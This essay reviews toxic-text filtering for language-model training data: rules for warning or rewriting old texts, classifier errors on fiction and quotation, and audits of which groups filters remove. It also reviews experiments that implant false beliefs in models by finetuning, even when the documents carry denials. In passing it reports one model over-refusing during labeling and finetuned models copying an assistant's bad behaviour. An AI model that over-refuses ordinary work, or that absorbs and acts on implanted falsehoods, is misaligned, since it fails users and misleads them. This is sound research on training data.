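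The rules start from a score of 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, and violence. A 0 means that the text may mention a stereotype or a violent act but does not promote it. A 1 means that it implies a biased belief or suggests violence indirectly, and a 2 that it expresses the bias clearly but without much aggression. A text gets a 3 if it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. A small classifier built for the purpose assigns the scores, and the total determines the treatment:

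- **Left alone:** a total of 0 to 3, with no single score above 2.
- **Written warning:** a total of 4 to 6, or a total of 3 that comes entirely from one dimension.
- **Rewriting:** a total of 7 or more.

Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, writes the warnings in the language of the original text and explains why the text might be harmful. If it finds nothing wrong, it notes this, and the note still goes into the corpus. For the most toxic texts, it writes a new version that is supposed to remove the toxic material but keep the style, the tone and the rest of the content.

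Consider an invented passage from a Victorian sea story:

"These islanders are thieves to a man," roared Captain Hale, "and their wives are worse. Flog the cook!" Ellen thought him a brute, and that night she took the cook some bread.

The passage has nothing to do with religion or disability, so it gets 0 for both. The other scores depend on how much weight the scorer gives to Ellen's reaction and the quotation marks.

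| Reading | Race and origin | Gender | Violence | Total | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author disapproves of Hale | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Left alone |
| The same, but the remark about wives counts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Warning |
| Hale's words as direct statements | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | Rewriting |

The first reading is close to how Arnett and colleagues hand-scored a real piece of fiction containing racist insults and threats. They gave it 2 for race and 1 for violence, partly because the narrator didn't seem to be someone readers should sympathize with. Under the rules, that passage would stay unchanged.

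A warning on the passage about Captain Hale might explain that he is voicing a prejudice common at the time and that flogging was a cruel punishment, while leaving the story intact. A rewritten version might read: "I have concerns about this crew," said Captain Hale. "Send the cook to me." In that version, Ellen would think him a brute for no reason, and her gift of bread would make little sense.

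Two dimensions can contribute at most 6 points, so a text has to score on at least three to qualify for rewriting. A pamphlet that only preached racial hatred and called for murder would score 3 for race and 3 for violence, and would go into the corpus with a warning, whereas Captain Hale's outburst, read literally, would be rewritten because his insults to the islanders' wives add a third dimension.

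### Does rewriting falsify the record?

Rewriting a historical source puts words into it that its author never wrote, and two sample rewrites printed by Arnett and colleagues show that this is a real problem. One is of an old newspaper article about the American South, which reported that Black people did all the manual work while many white people lived in idleness. The article used offensive language but criticized the arrangement, as the team's notes acknowledge. The rewrite replaces "whites" with "wealthy landowners" and "blacks" with "laborers", which turns an account of racial oppression into one about social class.

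The other article concerns John Mercer Langston, a Black candidate for Congress who argued that his opponents "stole votes" from him. The rewritten version changes "stole" to "mishandled", which turns an accusation of fraud into a complaint about carelessness. Under the team's hand-assigned scores, neither article qualifies for rewriting. The first had a total of 2, which means no treatment, and the second had a 3 for race alone, which means a warning.

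Maini and colleagues' rewriting has the same weakness. One of their examples turns a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a child asks a parent about an old picture. The page gives the place and year, describes the three victims, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The opening of the conversation leaves out the place and year and adds a description of people hanging from trees, which the page doesn't mention. The conversation clearly condemns the killings but contains less information about them.

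Arnett and colleagues reply that public-domain text is too scarce to discard. A developer training on the whole web can remove everything toxic and still have enough text, but one using only public-domain text may not. They also consider overcorrection almost as harmful as undercorrection, so they set lenient thresholds to preserve as much of the texts' historical character as possible.

The scarcity of training text is a good reason not to delete old books but a much weaker reason to rewrite them, because adding a warning keeps just as much text and leaves the original words unchanged. Rewriting would be the better choice if models ignored warnings in their training text, and there is some evidence that they do. But Arnett and colleagues didn't train a language model on the treated corpus, so they can't say whether warnings or rewriting would reduce toxic output.

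A developer could limit the damage from rewriting by keeping the original with a warning and adding the rewritten version as a separate document, marked as a modern adaptation. This would also add training text where it is scarce. If a model is trained only on the rewritten version, someone who asks it how newspapers of the time wrote about race could get an answer based on altered articles.

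## Can filters tell a novel or a quotation from abuse?

Developers who remove, label or rewrite toxic text must first find it with a word list or a classifier. If the classifier treats a villain's speech as the author's own, the developer will delete the scene, label it as bad, or have a language model rewrite it as a lesson. The filters that researchers have tested often make this mistake. Newer classifiers are better at separating text that discusses a harm from text that promotes it. But they do worst on pages that report someone else's hateful words, and their developers tested them on web pages and short texts, not novels.

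### What a novelist asserts

Philosophers have a fairly precise account of how writing a sentence in a newspaper differs from writing it in a novel. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) compares a report in the *New York Times* with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which a young officer potters around a garden near Dublin. The reporter makes an assertion, so she has to believe what she writes and be able to give evidence for it, and if it is false, she has made a mistake. Murdoch has no such commitments, so she hasn't made a mistake if the officer never existed, and it would be silly to ask for her evidence.

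Murdoch's words still have their ordinary meanings, so Searle needs another explanation of why she isn't committed to their truth. He argues that she is pretending to make assertions, as people pretend in charades, without intending to deceive anyone. Author and reader share conventions that suspend the usual commitments. In a first-person story, the author also pretends to be somebody else, as when Arthur Conan Doyle pretends to be Dr. Watson making assertions about his friend Sherlock Holmes.

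The same account applies to insults. The novelist has only pretended to report that Tom called bakers lazy fools. A racist narrator is a character too, even if the whole book is in his voice and no quotation marks separate his words from the author's.

Searle concludes that no feature of a text's words or grammar makes it fiction. A novelist and a reporter could write the same sentence and differ only in what they meant to do with it. If he is right, a filter given only a passage can never establish with certainty whether it is fiction. It may still make a good guess, because fiction has typical signs, such as "said Tom" or "once upon a time", and Searle says that people have no difficulty recognizing it. But many passages from the middle of a novel contain few of these signs.

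Novelists can make assertions in their fiction. Searle considers Tolstoy's remark about happy families at the beginning of *Anna Karenina* a genuine assertion, and he thinks almost any important work of fiction conveys a message. *Assertions in Fictions* (García-Carpintero, 2019) explains how this might work. Someone who answers a dinner invitation with "I have to study" is also telling the host that they can't come. Similarly, a novelist can tell readers something about the real world by inviting them to imagine something. In Ian Fleming's *Thunderball*, the description of a drab island in the Bahamas with beautiful beaches is both part of an invented story and a claim about a real island.

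Sometimes the narrator is wrong even about what happens in the story. García-Carpintero's example is Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, whose narrator believes that he is a deposed king and that an assassin sent to kill him shot a poet by accident. Readers have to work out that the killer mistook the poet for a judge who had him locked up.

A novelist may give a narrator hateful opinions in order to attack them. But a novelist could also make a hateful claim about real people by writing a story in which every member of some group is a thief and every likable character says so. A filter therefore can't let all fiction through, and the evidence it needs to tell these cases apart may be spread over several hundred pages.

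### Two passages from BookCorpus

The two BookCorpus examples that Gehman and colleagues print are short enough for Perspective to score in full, so the missing context was the rest of the book.

In the passage that scored 0.98, a man called Carlos bellows at someone called Marchetti. He swears that he will never recognize Marchetti and that Marchetti will never be an "Elitario". He calls Marchetti a mongrel and the runt of a litter, and insults Marchetti's mother. The references to recognition and to the mother suggest that Carlos is a father, or the head of a family, rejecting an illegitimate child, but that is a guess from a few short sentences.

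Anyone who had read the whole book would know whether the guess is right, whether "Elitario" is a family, a club or a ruling class, and whether Carlos comes to regret what he said. If Marchetti is the hero, the outburst probably serves to make readers dislike Carlos, and a milder version would do that less well.

The words "Carlos bellowed" signal that a character is speaking. But the passage as printed has no quotation marks, and words like "you're" have lost their apostrophes, perhaps because of a fault in converting the ebook. If Perspective received the text in this form, it scored the passage without the quotation marks, which are one of the clearest parts of the frame.

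The passage that scored 0.84 contains no insults or dialogue. A woman, Jessica, notices a savage look in Kyle's eyes, remembers the same look in another man's, and thinks of a rapist. Perspective defines toxicity in terms of rude or disrespectful comments, and the passage doesn't seem to contain any. The score probably comes from the words about sex and sexual violence. A reader of the whole book would know what the other man did, whether Jessica is right about Kyle, and whether she gets away from him.

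A critic might still object that the passage connects the look with years without sex, which could suggest that men rape because they are sexually deprived. If the novel as a whole supports that idea, it may be making an indirect assertion of the kind García-Carpintero describes, and a bad one. The author may not share the idea, though, if it is only a frightened thought of Jessica's. A toxicity score can't show which reading is right, and even a careful reader couldn't tell from the three sentences alone.

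If somebody posted Carlos's outburst under a news article, nearly everyone would call it toxic. Perspective is built to predict that reaction, so in that sense 0.98 is a good score. The mistake comes when a developer uses that prediction to decide whether a novel is abusive. Gehman and colleagues chose both passages to illustrate high scores, so the passages don't show how often this happens among the 9.1% of sentences that Perspective flagged. Finding out would require checking a random sample of those sentences in the books they came from.

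### Old books and newspapers

Arnett and colleagues ran into similar problems with Common Corpus, their collection of public-domain text. Before building a classifier of their own, they tried existing ones from Hugging Face and looked at the texts with the highest scores. They print these scores from a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019:

| Text | Score | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
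| A drunken man cuts his mother's throat with a razor | 0.99 | Words about violence |
| Rules from the Bible about food and tithes | 0.99 | Archaic language |
| A French description of old church bells, badly scanned | 0.97 | Capital letters, garbled characters and a foreign language |

Arnett and colleagues describe the razor passage as literary, although it reads more like a newspaper crime report, since it gives the time of the attack as "this morning". Either way, the writer is horrified and calls the killing a "dreadful act". The only hostile words are the killer's, and they are in quotation marks.

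Another example from Arnett and colleagues comes from a newspaper page on which advice on managing workers, an advertisement for baking powder and a notice about the census had run together. They think the classifier reacted to the phrase "fear, hate and strike" and to the word "army". The advice says that men will either fear and hate their bosses or love and obey them, and the notice mentions the army only to say that there would be more census takers than soldiers.

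These explanations are guesses based on reading the texts. One could test them by deleting "army" or modernizing the Bible's grammar, then seeing how far the score falls. The Bible passage contains at least one other possible cause, because it forbids cooking "a kid in his mother's milk". The kid is a young goat, but in the online comments used to train toxicity classifiers, "kid" nearly always means a child.

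Word lists have the same trouble with old meanings. Arnett and colleagues found that one common entry, originally the term for a female dog, appeared often in a set of historical newspapers and always referred to an animal. They don't give an error rate for old texts, and examples taken from the top of the scale probably include the worst mistakes. Still, a developer who used such a classifier on Common Corpus would lose some harmless text.

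### Celadon

Arnett and colleagues built Celadon, a small classifier, to assign the five scores, each from 0 to 3, used in their rules for warnings and rewriting. Training it took more labeled examples than they could afford to pay people to write or check. Human annotators labeled only about 15 passages, which the team used to choose a language model for the labeling and refine its instructions. Claude 3 Haiku refused more often than the others and gave too many scores of 3, and GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1 agreed best with the human scores, so the team used it to label two million passages in nine languages.

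The team instructed Llama to set a high bar for toxicity, and the human annotators disregarded slurs and offensive terms, so that the labels would reflect what a passage expressed rather than its vocabulary. One passage the humans labeled was a newspaper account of a family who hear a strange noise and find a baby in the yard. The annotators gave it a 1 for violence because the baby's death might upset readers, but they noted the literary tone and judged the text harmless.

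Arnett and colleagues trained Celadon on about 640,000 of Llama's labels and tested it on another 133,000. Its plain accuracy ranged from 80% for violence to 98.5% for ability. The team points out that these figures overstate how well it works, since about 97.9% of the training passages scored 0 for ability and a program that always answered 0 would do almost as well on that dimension. They prefer a weighted accuracy that accounts for the uneven mix of scores, and on that measure Celadon gets between 70% and 75% on each dimension. When it is wrong, it tends to score a little too low, which suits a team that wants to keep as much old text as possible.

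The bigger weakness is that the test compares Celadon with Llama, and the evidence that Llama agrees with people comes from a handful of passages. Arnett and colleagues also found that Llama, like the other models they tried, was very sensitive to any description of violent events. Celadon learned from Llama's labels, so it probably has some of this oversensitivity, which they built it to avoid.

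The reason to use a small classifier is speed. On one high-end graphics processor, Celadon scored 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama took 205 minutes. At that rate, Llama would need about 34,000 hours to score a billion passages, though a developer with a thousand such processors could finish in a day and a half. Processing time is therefore a good reason for a small team to use a simple filter, but a much weaker one for a leading lab.

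### Whose writing gets removed

Filters also make mistakes about text that isn't fiction, and these mistakes affect some groups of people more than others. C4, for example, was filtered with a word list that contains many sexual terms and doesn't distinguish pornography from advice on sexual health. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that lists of this kind remove harmless text by gay and transgender people, sex educators and sex workers, along with ordinary mentions of body parts and identities.

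Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective, a toxicity classifier, gave somewhat higher scores to text that resembled African American English. The correlation was weak (0.16 for the first halves of their sentences and 0.21 for the second halves), but they warn that filtering with Perspective could reduce the amount of writing by African American authors in a corpus.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how different filters affect mentions of real people. They took five samples of about 100,000 web pages each from Common Crawl and used Wikidata, a public database, to look up the gender and origin of the people named. "Post-colonial" is their term for people with origins in formerly colonized countries. The table shows what share of these mentions appear in sentences that each filter would remove.

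| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |

Every filter removed the largest share from one of the two groups of women, though the difference is tiny for Perspective. A developer who wants to exclude pornography would intend some of this, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor. But if pornography supplies many of a corpus's mentions of women, removing it without adding anything else leaves women less visible.

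The five HateBase entries that turned up most often included "slave" and "married to". A filter that drops every sentence containing either one would damage a history of the Atlantic slave trade and many biographies and romances. The classifiers also disagreed a lot. Of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, profanity-check also flagged only 36%, so a developer's choice of filter largely determines which sentences are removed.

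Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on language models to see how developers filter harmful text. They found eight approaches, ranging from lists of blocked websites to human review. Developers had become less open about their filters and less interested in the effects on different groups. One report, on Google's Gemma, described its filtering in a short, general paragraph about heuristics and classifiers. Outsiders therefore have to test publicly available filters and hope that the private ones are similar.

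### The 2026 audit

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four pretraining filters and three guardrails with human judgment on Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or origin. The filters were C4's word list, HateBase, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model further trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails, which are classifiers that check users' prompts to a finished model and its replies, were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came from academic research.

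Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They also had the option to explain what harm keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged.

One sentence the students would have kept describes how the public received a Black woman who sang frankly about sex in the early 1970s. Another discusses a drag queen in a story who seems to stand for a real activist, so a filter that removed it would remove literary criticism. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which one student wanted to keep for people who have warts. The students most often wanted to keep a sentence because it contained practical information (76 sentences) or political viewpoints (54).

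The 88.5% can't be taken as a general error rate for filters because the researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and these are likely to be the hard cases. The sentences were also judged by two interns from the research team, who can't represent the public. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but since both usually chose to keep a sentence, they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Because the interns judged single sentences, many of these mistakes come from misjudging the sentence itself rather than from missing context further away.

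The audit also compared how often each system flagged sentences about different groups. Figures are percentages, and "cisgender" means not transgender.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

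These percentages are high because they cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't mean that C4's list removes three quarters of everything written about transgender people. Suppose that the filters flag 100 of 1,000 such sentences. At the table's rate, the word list would have flagged about 77 of those 100, but the table doesn't cover the other 900. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted all mentions, so their much smaller percentages are a better guide to how much text a filter removes, although they didn't report on transgender people separately.

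The comparison also doesn't prove that the systems flag sentences because of the identity itself. Sentences about transgender people in this set may be more sexual than the others, since pornographic sites use "transgender" and related words as search terms. Sexual content also probably explains why three of the systems flagged more than 95% of sentences that mention Central Americans. One of the three was the list of mostly sexual words, while HateBERT flagged only 0.4%. Most of these sentences probably came from pornography or escort advertising. HateBase flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, 3.5% against 5.7%, because its slurs don't include words specific to transgender people.

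The filters missed abuse too. MD-Judge classified as toxic or demeaning 2,948 sentences that all four filters had passed. Some of those will be MD-Judge's mistakes, but Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the filters often fail to catch explicit hate speech. A developer who raised the threshold to save the sentence about warts would therefore let even more abuse through.

### Separating discussion from promotion

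Mendu and colleagues tried to build a less crude filter that uses context. They started with web pages that GPT-4 Omni had labeled "toxic" if they promoted a harm, "topical" if they only discussed one, and "safe" otherwise. The difference between "toxic" and "topical" is close to the distinction between use and mention.

Two experts labeled 491 pages. When GPT-4 Omni flagged a page as toxic, it was right 87% of the time, and it found 79% of the toxic pages. Perspective was right 80% of the time and found 51%, but it was at a disadvantage because it wasn't designed to detect fraud guides or health disinformation. GPT-4 Omni did worse on hate and violence, the category closest to toxic language, where it was right 73% of the time and found 61% of the toxic pages. Those figures are rough because only 43 pages were toxic in that category.

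Running GPT-4 Omni on a whole corpus would have been expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 pages. They report precision, the share of pages flagged for a category that belong in it, and recall, the share of pages in the category that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

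| Type of harm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Misinformation and bias | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Sexual | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Illegal activities | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Any of these | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The first row matters more here than the headline result, an overall F1 of 0.85. About 41 of every 100 pages that HarmFormer flags for promoting hate or violence don't belong in that category, and it misses more than half of the pages that do. The test also used GPT-4 Omni's labels as the correct answers, so any mistake that HarmFormer learned from GPT-4 Omni counts as correct.

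Mendu and colleagues found that most of the false alarms were "reporting" pages, which relay what one person or organization said against another without supporting it. The news story about the mayor's letter calling bakers lazy fools is an example. GPT-4 Omni, whose labels HarmFormer learned from, also had trouble with such pages. So, at least for hateful language, the classifier is weakest on the distinction it was meant to draw.

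On a public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, HarmFormer caught 84% of the toxic examples, while Perspective caught only 55%. But 36% of the texts HarmFormer flagged were harmless, compared with 18% for Perspective. A developer whose main worry is losing good text might prefer Perspective, the older tool.

### Would it work on novels?

Mendu and colleagues published a table of categories that doesn't include fiction. They suggest keeping pages such as news, research, education and health advice, and the closest example to literature is "artistic nudity in cultural contexts". A novel isn't a neutral discussion of a harmful subject, and it usually isn't an attempt to promote one.

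The two passages from BookCorpus show the difficulty. Carlos's tirade is too personal to count as the systematic promotion of racial hatred, but it isn't neutral documentation either, so the model might label it safe, topical or toxic depending on how it interprets the instructions. Jessica fears sexual violence from Kyle. Under this scheme, a page is toxic if it presents sex without consent as normal. Her passage does roughly the opposite, but nothing in the category for acceptable sexual content resembles a thriller. Romance, the largest genre in BookCorpus, may fare worst, because Mendu and colleagues count "racy descriptions" that sexualize people among the harmful material they found in C4 and FineWeb.

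Length is also a problem, because HarmFormer can take in only 1,024 tokens at once, or roughly 770 words. That is much longer than the 500-character chunks that Mendu and colleagues cut pages into for Perspective, and it would cover most news stories, but it is less than 1% of an average novel in BookCorpus. If Carlos gets what he deserves two hundred pages later, HarmFormer can't use that scene. Larger and more recent language models can process a whole book, and they may also be better at judging quoted speech than GPT-4 Omni, a 2024 model.

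For books, developers could avoid part of the problem by using information from outside the text. Searle argues that the words alone don't make a text fiction, but publishers, libraries and sites like Smashwords, the source of the BookCorpus novels, record which books are novels. Keeping that information with each file takes almost no extra work, and it lets a developer use a separate filter for fiction, with a higher threshold and no penalty for a character's swearing. It wouldn't help with chapters copied onto a web page without a title. It also wouldn't catch a novel written as propaganda, because a person or a model would still have to read enough of the book to tell which side it favors.

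## Do models learn how a passage is meant when they train on it?

If a model learns that a villain's speech belongs to the villain, a filter that lets the speech through does little harm. Learning this could mean only that the model expects insults more in dialogue than in recipes, or it could mean that the model keeps a character's words separate from what it tells users in its own voice. Models do seem to learn what kind of language belongs in dialogue. But when researchers trained models on text labeled as false or fictional, the models mostly learned the content, and the labels had little effect.

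### Opening quotation marks

Some early evidence comes from prompts that Gehman and colleagues found especially likely to draw toxic text. For 1,225 of about 100,000 prompts, each of the five unmodified models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. For 327 of those prompts, so did every version of GPT-2 that the team had treated to reduce toxic output.

Many of these prompts were toxic to begin with. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A plausible reason for the quotation marks is that journalists rarely swear in their own voice but often quote people who do. A model that learns this pattern from news sites will assign rude words a higher probability after an opening quotation mark.

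Some of the model outputs that Gehman and colleagues print fit this idea. Given a prompt ending "someone being an", GPT-3 supplied an insult and then attributed it to a speaker by adding "the user replied". In a text that GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, a slur appears in quotation marks, followed by "she screams".

But the team noticed the pattern by reading the prompts and didn't count how often it occurred. Quotation marks are common in news stories, so plenty of prompts with harmless continuations may contain them too. A better test would give models the same prompts with and without quotation marks. Even a clear result would show only that a model predicts ruder language in speech, not that it separates the speaker's opinion from the reporter's.

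The finding also makes toxic generation harder to measure. A model that correctly predicts what an angry witness told a newspaper gets a high toxicity score, much as it would if it insulted someone directly.

### What novels taught BERT

Roland and So measured what fiction adds to a model by training two versions of BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. One trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels.

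On new passages from Wikipedia, the version trained with novels guessed slightly fewer hidden words correctly overall, 63% compared with 65% for the version trained without them. On new passages from novels, it guessed 66% correctly, compared with 54%. On average, training on fiction roughly doubled the probability that the model gave to the correct word in a novel.

Even on Wikipedia, the novels improved predictions for about two dozen words, including "you", "she", "asks", "know", "want" and "could". Predictions for some first names, such as Michelle and Ronnie, got worse. The most relevant gain is on "wouldn't", because it appeared only inside quotation marks in the Wikipedia test passages. The novels seem to have made the model better at predicting quoted speech in Wikipedia articles.

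Roland and So also had the models generate sentences without a prompt. The Wikipedia version wrote about elections, bird nests and chart positions. About half of the sentences from the other version included dialogue, and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions, even though novels supplied only a quarter of its training text. These proportions are rough, because the sample was only fifty sentences and the sampling method favors common words. Still, a model may quite easily write like a novelist when nothing indicates what kind of text to produce.

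Finally, Roland and So looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had helped most, and took one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had at least two characters. In one, a woman in a hospital bed takes a man's clenched jaw as a sign that he wants to argue. A model has to track who is speaking and how the others react to predict such text well, and a reader needs the same information to understand a villain's insult. But Roland and So didn't examine insults, and a model could predict dialogue well and still repeat a character's opinions as facts.

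### Training on text marked as false

The strongest evidence that models ignore a passage's framing during training comes from experiments published in May 2026 on an effect called Negation Neglect. The researchers made up six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that treated it as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document, explaining that the story was invented and that nobody should believe it.

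The researchers finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on the documents for each claim. They asked each copy 50 questions about its claim, some designed to detect a model that had only learned to repeat it. They counted a model as believing a claim if it answered as though the claim were true. The table gives average belief rates.

| What the model received | Belief in the claims |
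|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Finetuning on documents without denials | 92.4% |
| Finetuning on documents with denials | 88.6% |
| Finetuning on documents with denials and the true facts | 39.9% |
| Documents with denials in the prompt, no finetuning | 15.3% |

Belief in the claims rose by about 90 percentage points without denials and by about 86 with them. Results were similar when the researchers put a denial immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Adding the true facts, such as the name of the sprinter who won, helped more but still left a good deal of false belief. Yet the same model mostly rejected the claims when the documents were in its prompt, so it could understand the denials.

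Denying a claim did work when the denial was inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win". The researchers wrote new documents this way and tested them on two claims. Belief was 0% for one and 7% for the other, which was that an invented man named Brennan Holloway was a dentist. The model denied this when answering open questions, but it still tended to write "dentist" when filling a gap in a sentence. The documents had presumably linked the name with the job, even though they all denied it. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, belief fell to 1.6%.

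Other labels worked no better than denials. The researchers tested four on a smaller Qwen model, including a statement that the claim was fictional and a statement that it had a 3% chance of being true. Belief in the claim rose from 12% to more than 97% in every case.

The fiction label is the closest of these tests to the problem of novels, but it isn't very close, because a document labeled as fiction differs from a story with a narrator, scenes and characters. One critic suggested putting the false claim into an actual story, which might work better because models have been trained on millions of stories and very few documents with repeated denials of their own content.

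The effect can also extend from beliefs to behavior. The researchers wrote conversations in which an AI assistant behaves badly, and began each one with a warning that the model should not respond this way. After finetuning on these documents, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved badly about as often as it did when the warnings were left out. The effect seemed strongest on questions similar to those in the training conversations. Some other models didn't show the effect.

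### Why the denials fail

Pretraining and this kind of finetuning both reward a model for predicting the words of a document. If the document describes Ed Sheeran crossing the finish line and collecting a medal, the model predicts the text better once its parameters link the singer to the race. The denial at the top is only a few sentences long, and learning that the story is false helps little in predicting the rest.

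A model could still learn to predict the documents without accepting the claim, for example by learning that a certain kind of document describes Sheeran as an Olympic champion. The researchers tested whether training could produce such a model, using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They finetuned a model on documents full of denials, together with 150 questions about the claim and answers that did not support it.

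With the extra questions, the model rejected the claim about the eruption in conversation and predicted new documents of the same kind just as well as a model trained without them, with an average penalty of 1.12 for both. When the researchers then removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly.

The documents are compatible with either belief, but training on them alone pushes the model toward accepting the claim. The researchers call this an inductive bias, a tendency of training to produce one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. They don't explain where the bias comes from.

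In another small experiment that may help, they placed a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message before each document, and did not train the model to predict that paragraph. The model did not come to believe the claim, although it still trained on every document in full. A likely reason is that the model could get the claim from the message, so predicting the document did not require storing the claim in its parameters.

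### Disclaimers that models recognize

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had already found that disclaimers often fail. They finetuned Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 documents supporting a false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One such fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The finetuned models tended to apply the false facts in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven. They also defended most of these facts when another model argued against them.

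The team then put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. The disclaimers reduced belief in egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones.

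Yet when Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognized that the documents were false. The researchers suggest that the models may not use this ability during training, or that they may recognize the falsehood and absorb the content anyway.

The two studies differ on absurd claims. A model learned that Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal despite the denials, though the claim is hardly plausible. But it is physically possible for a singer to win a race, and Slocum and colleagues used different models and documents. In experiments like the Vesuvius one, belief also returned most strongly for the more plausible claims.

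Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models' belief in the claims stayed about the same. Earlier research had suggested that models learn to give more weight to sources that look reliable, but any such effect was too weak to show up here. For toxic language, this is a reason to doubt that a model automatically gives less weight to an extremist forum than to a newspaper.

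One treatment completely prevented the model from believing a false story. The researchers finetuned it on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend the story was true. The instruction included the story and stated that it was false. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer behaved as if the story were true. Putting a similar instruction at the top of ordinary documents worked less well.

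Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its usual truthful behavior. If so, a model that treated a novel's narrator as a role might absorb less from the novel. But the opening instruction also contained the false story, so the model may simply have drawn on that, as it could draw on the user's message in the later experiment.

### Why models know that Hogwarts is invented

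Models train on a lot of fiction, yet they seldom mistake famous characters for real people. Several critics of the Negation Neglect experiments immediately pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the finetuning results.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured how well a small Qwen model (8 billion parameters) distinguishes real things from fictional ones. They asked whether a named thing was "real or fictional", supplied the beginning of the answer, and compared the probabilities the model gave the two words. The fictional names included famous ones, such as Hogwarts and Mordor, and ones they invented, such as the Ondari River. Each was paired with a real name of the same type, such as the Irrawaddy for the Ondari.

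They then repeated the test on 25 copies of the model, each finetuned on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. The table gives the average probability of "real".

| Names | Original model | After finetuning on a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| Real counterparts of famous fiction | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Made-up names | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Real counterparts of made-up names | 0.946 | 0.963 |

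The probability for real names minus the probability for fictional ones measures how well the model separates the two. This score fell from 0.992 to 0.925 for famous fiction and from 0.938 to 0.620 for made-up names. Learning one falsehood had made the models far more likely to treat a made-up river or mineral as real, but they still treated Hogwarts as fictional.

The documents in this experiment presented the false facts as true, without any fiction label, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of labels. It does suggest that a model's knowledge of famous fiction is harder to change than its general sense of what exists, which would make sense if models learned about famous fiction largely from what people write about it.

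A model may learn that Harry Potter is fictional from writing about the books rather than from the novels themselves. Many reviews, encyclopedia entries and interviews describe him as a character in a series of novels. These descriptions state the information within the sentence itself, and denials worked when they were written the same way. One of the Negation Neglect researchers also recalled that when half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence, belief in the more absurd claims fell to near zero.

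The content of a story may also help. A new claim about wizards fits easily with what a model has already learned about fictional wizards. *Negation Neglect* reports a similar effect in a model trained on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. In its reasoning, the model often recalled the event and then dismissed it as fiction, perhaps from the disaster film *San Andreas*. The researchers later thought they had trained this model too gently, so the example is weak evidence. A realistic novel about an invented senator would give a model far fewer clues that it is fiction.

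Another possible explanation is repetition. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in a false fact typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or between 1 million and 5 million tokens. That is roughly 8 to 40 novels' worth of text supporting one claim. Most events in most novels are covered in far less text. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because there is far more text than this about Harry Potter, and models don't treat him as real.

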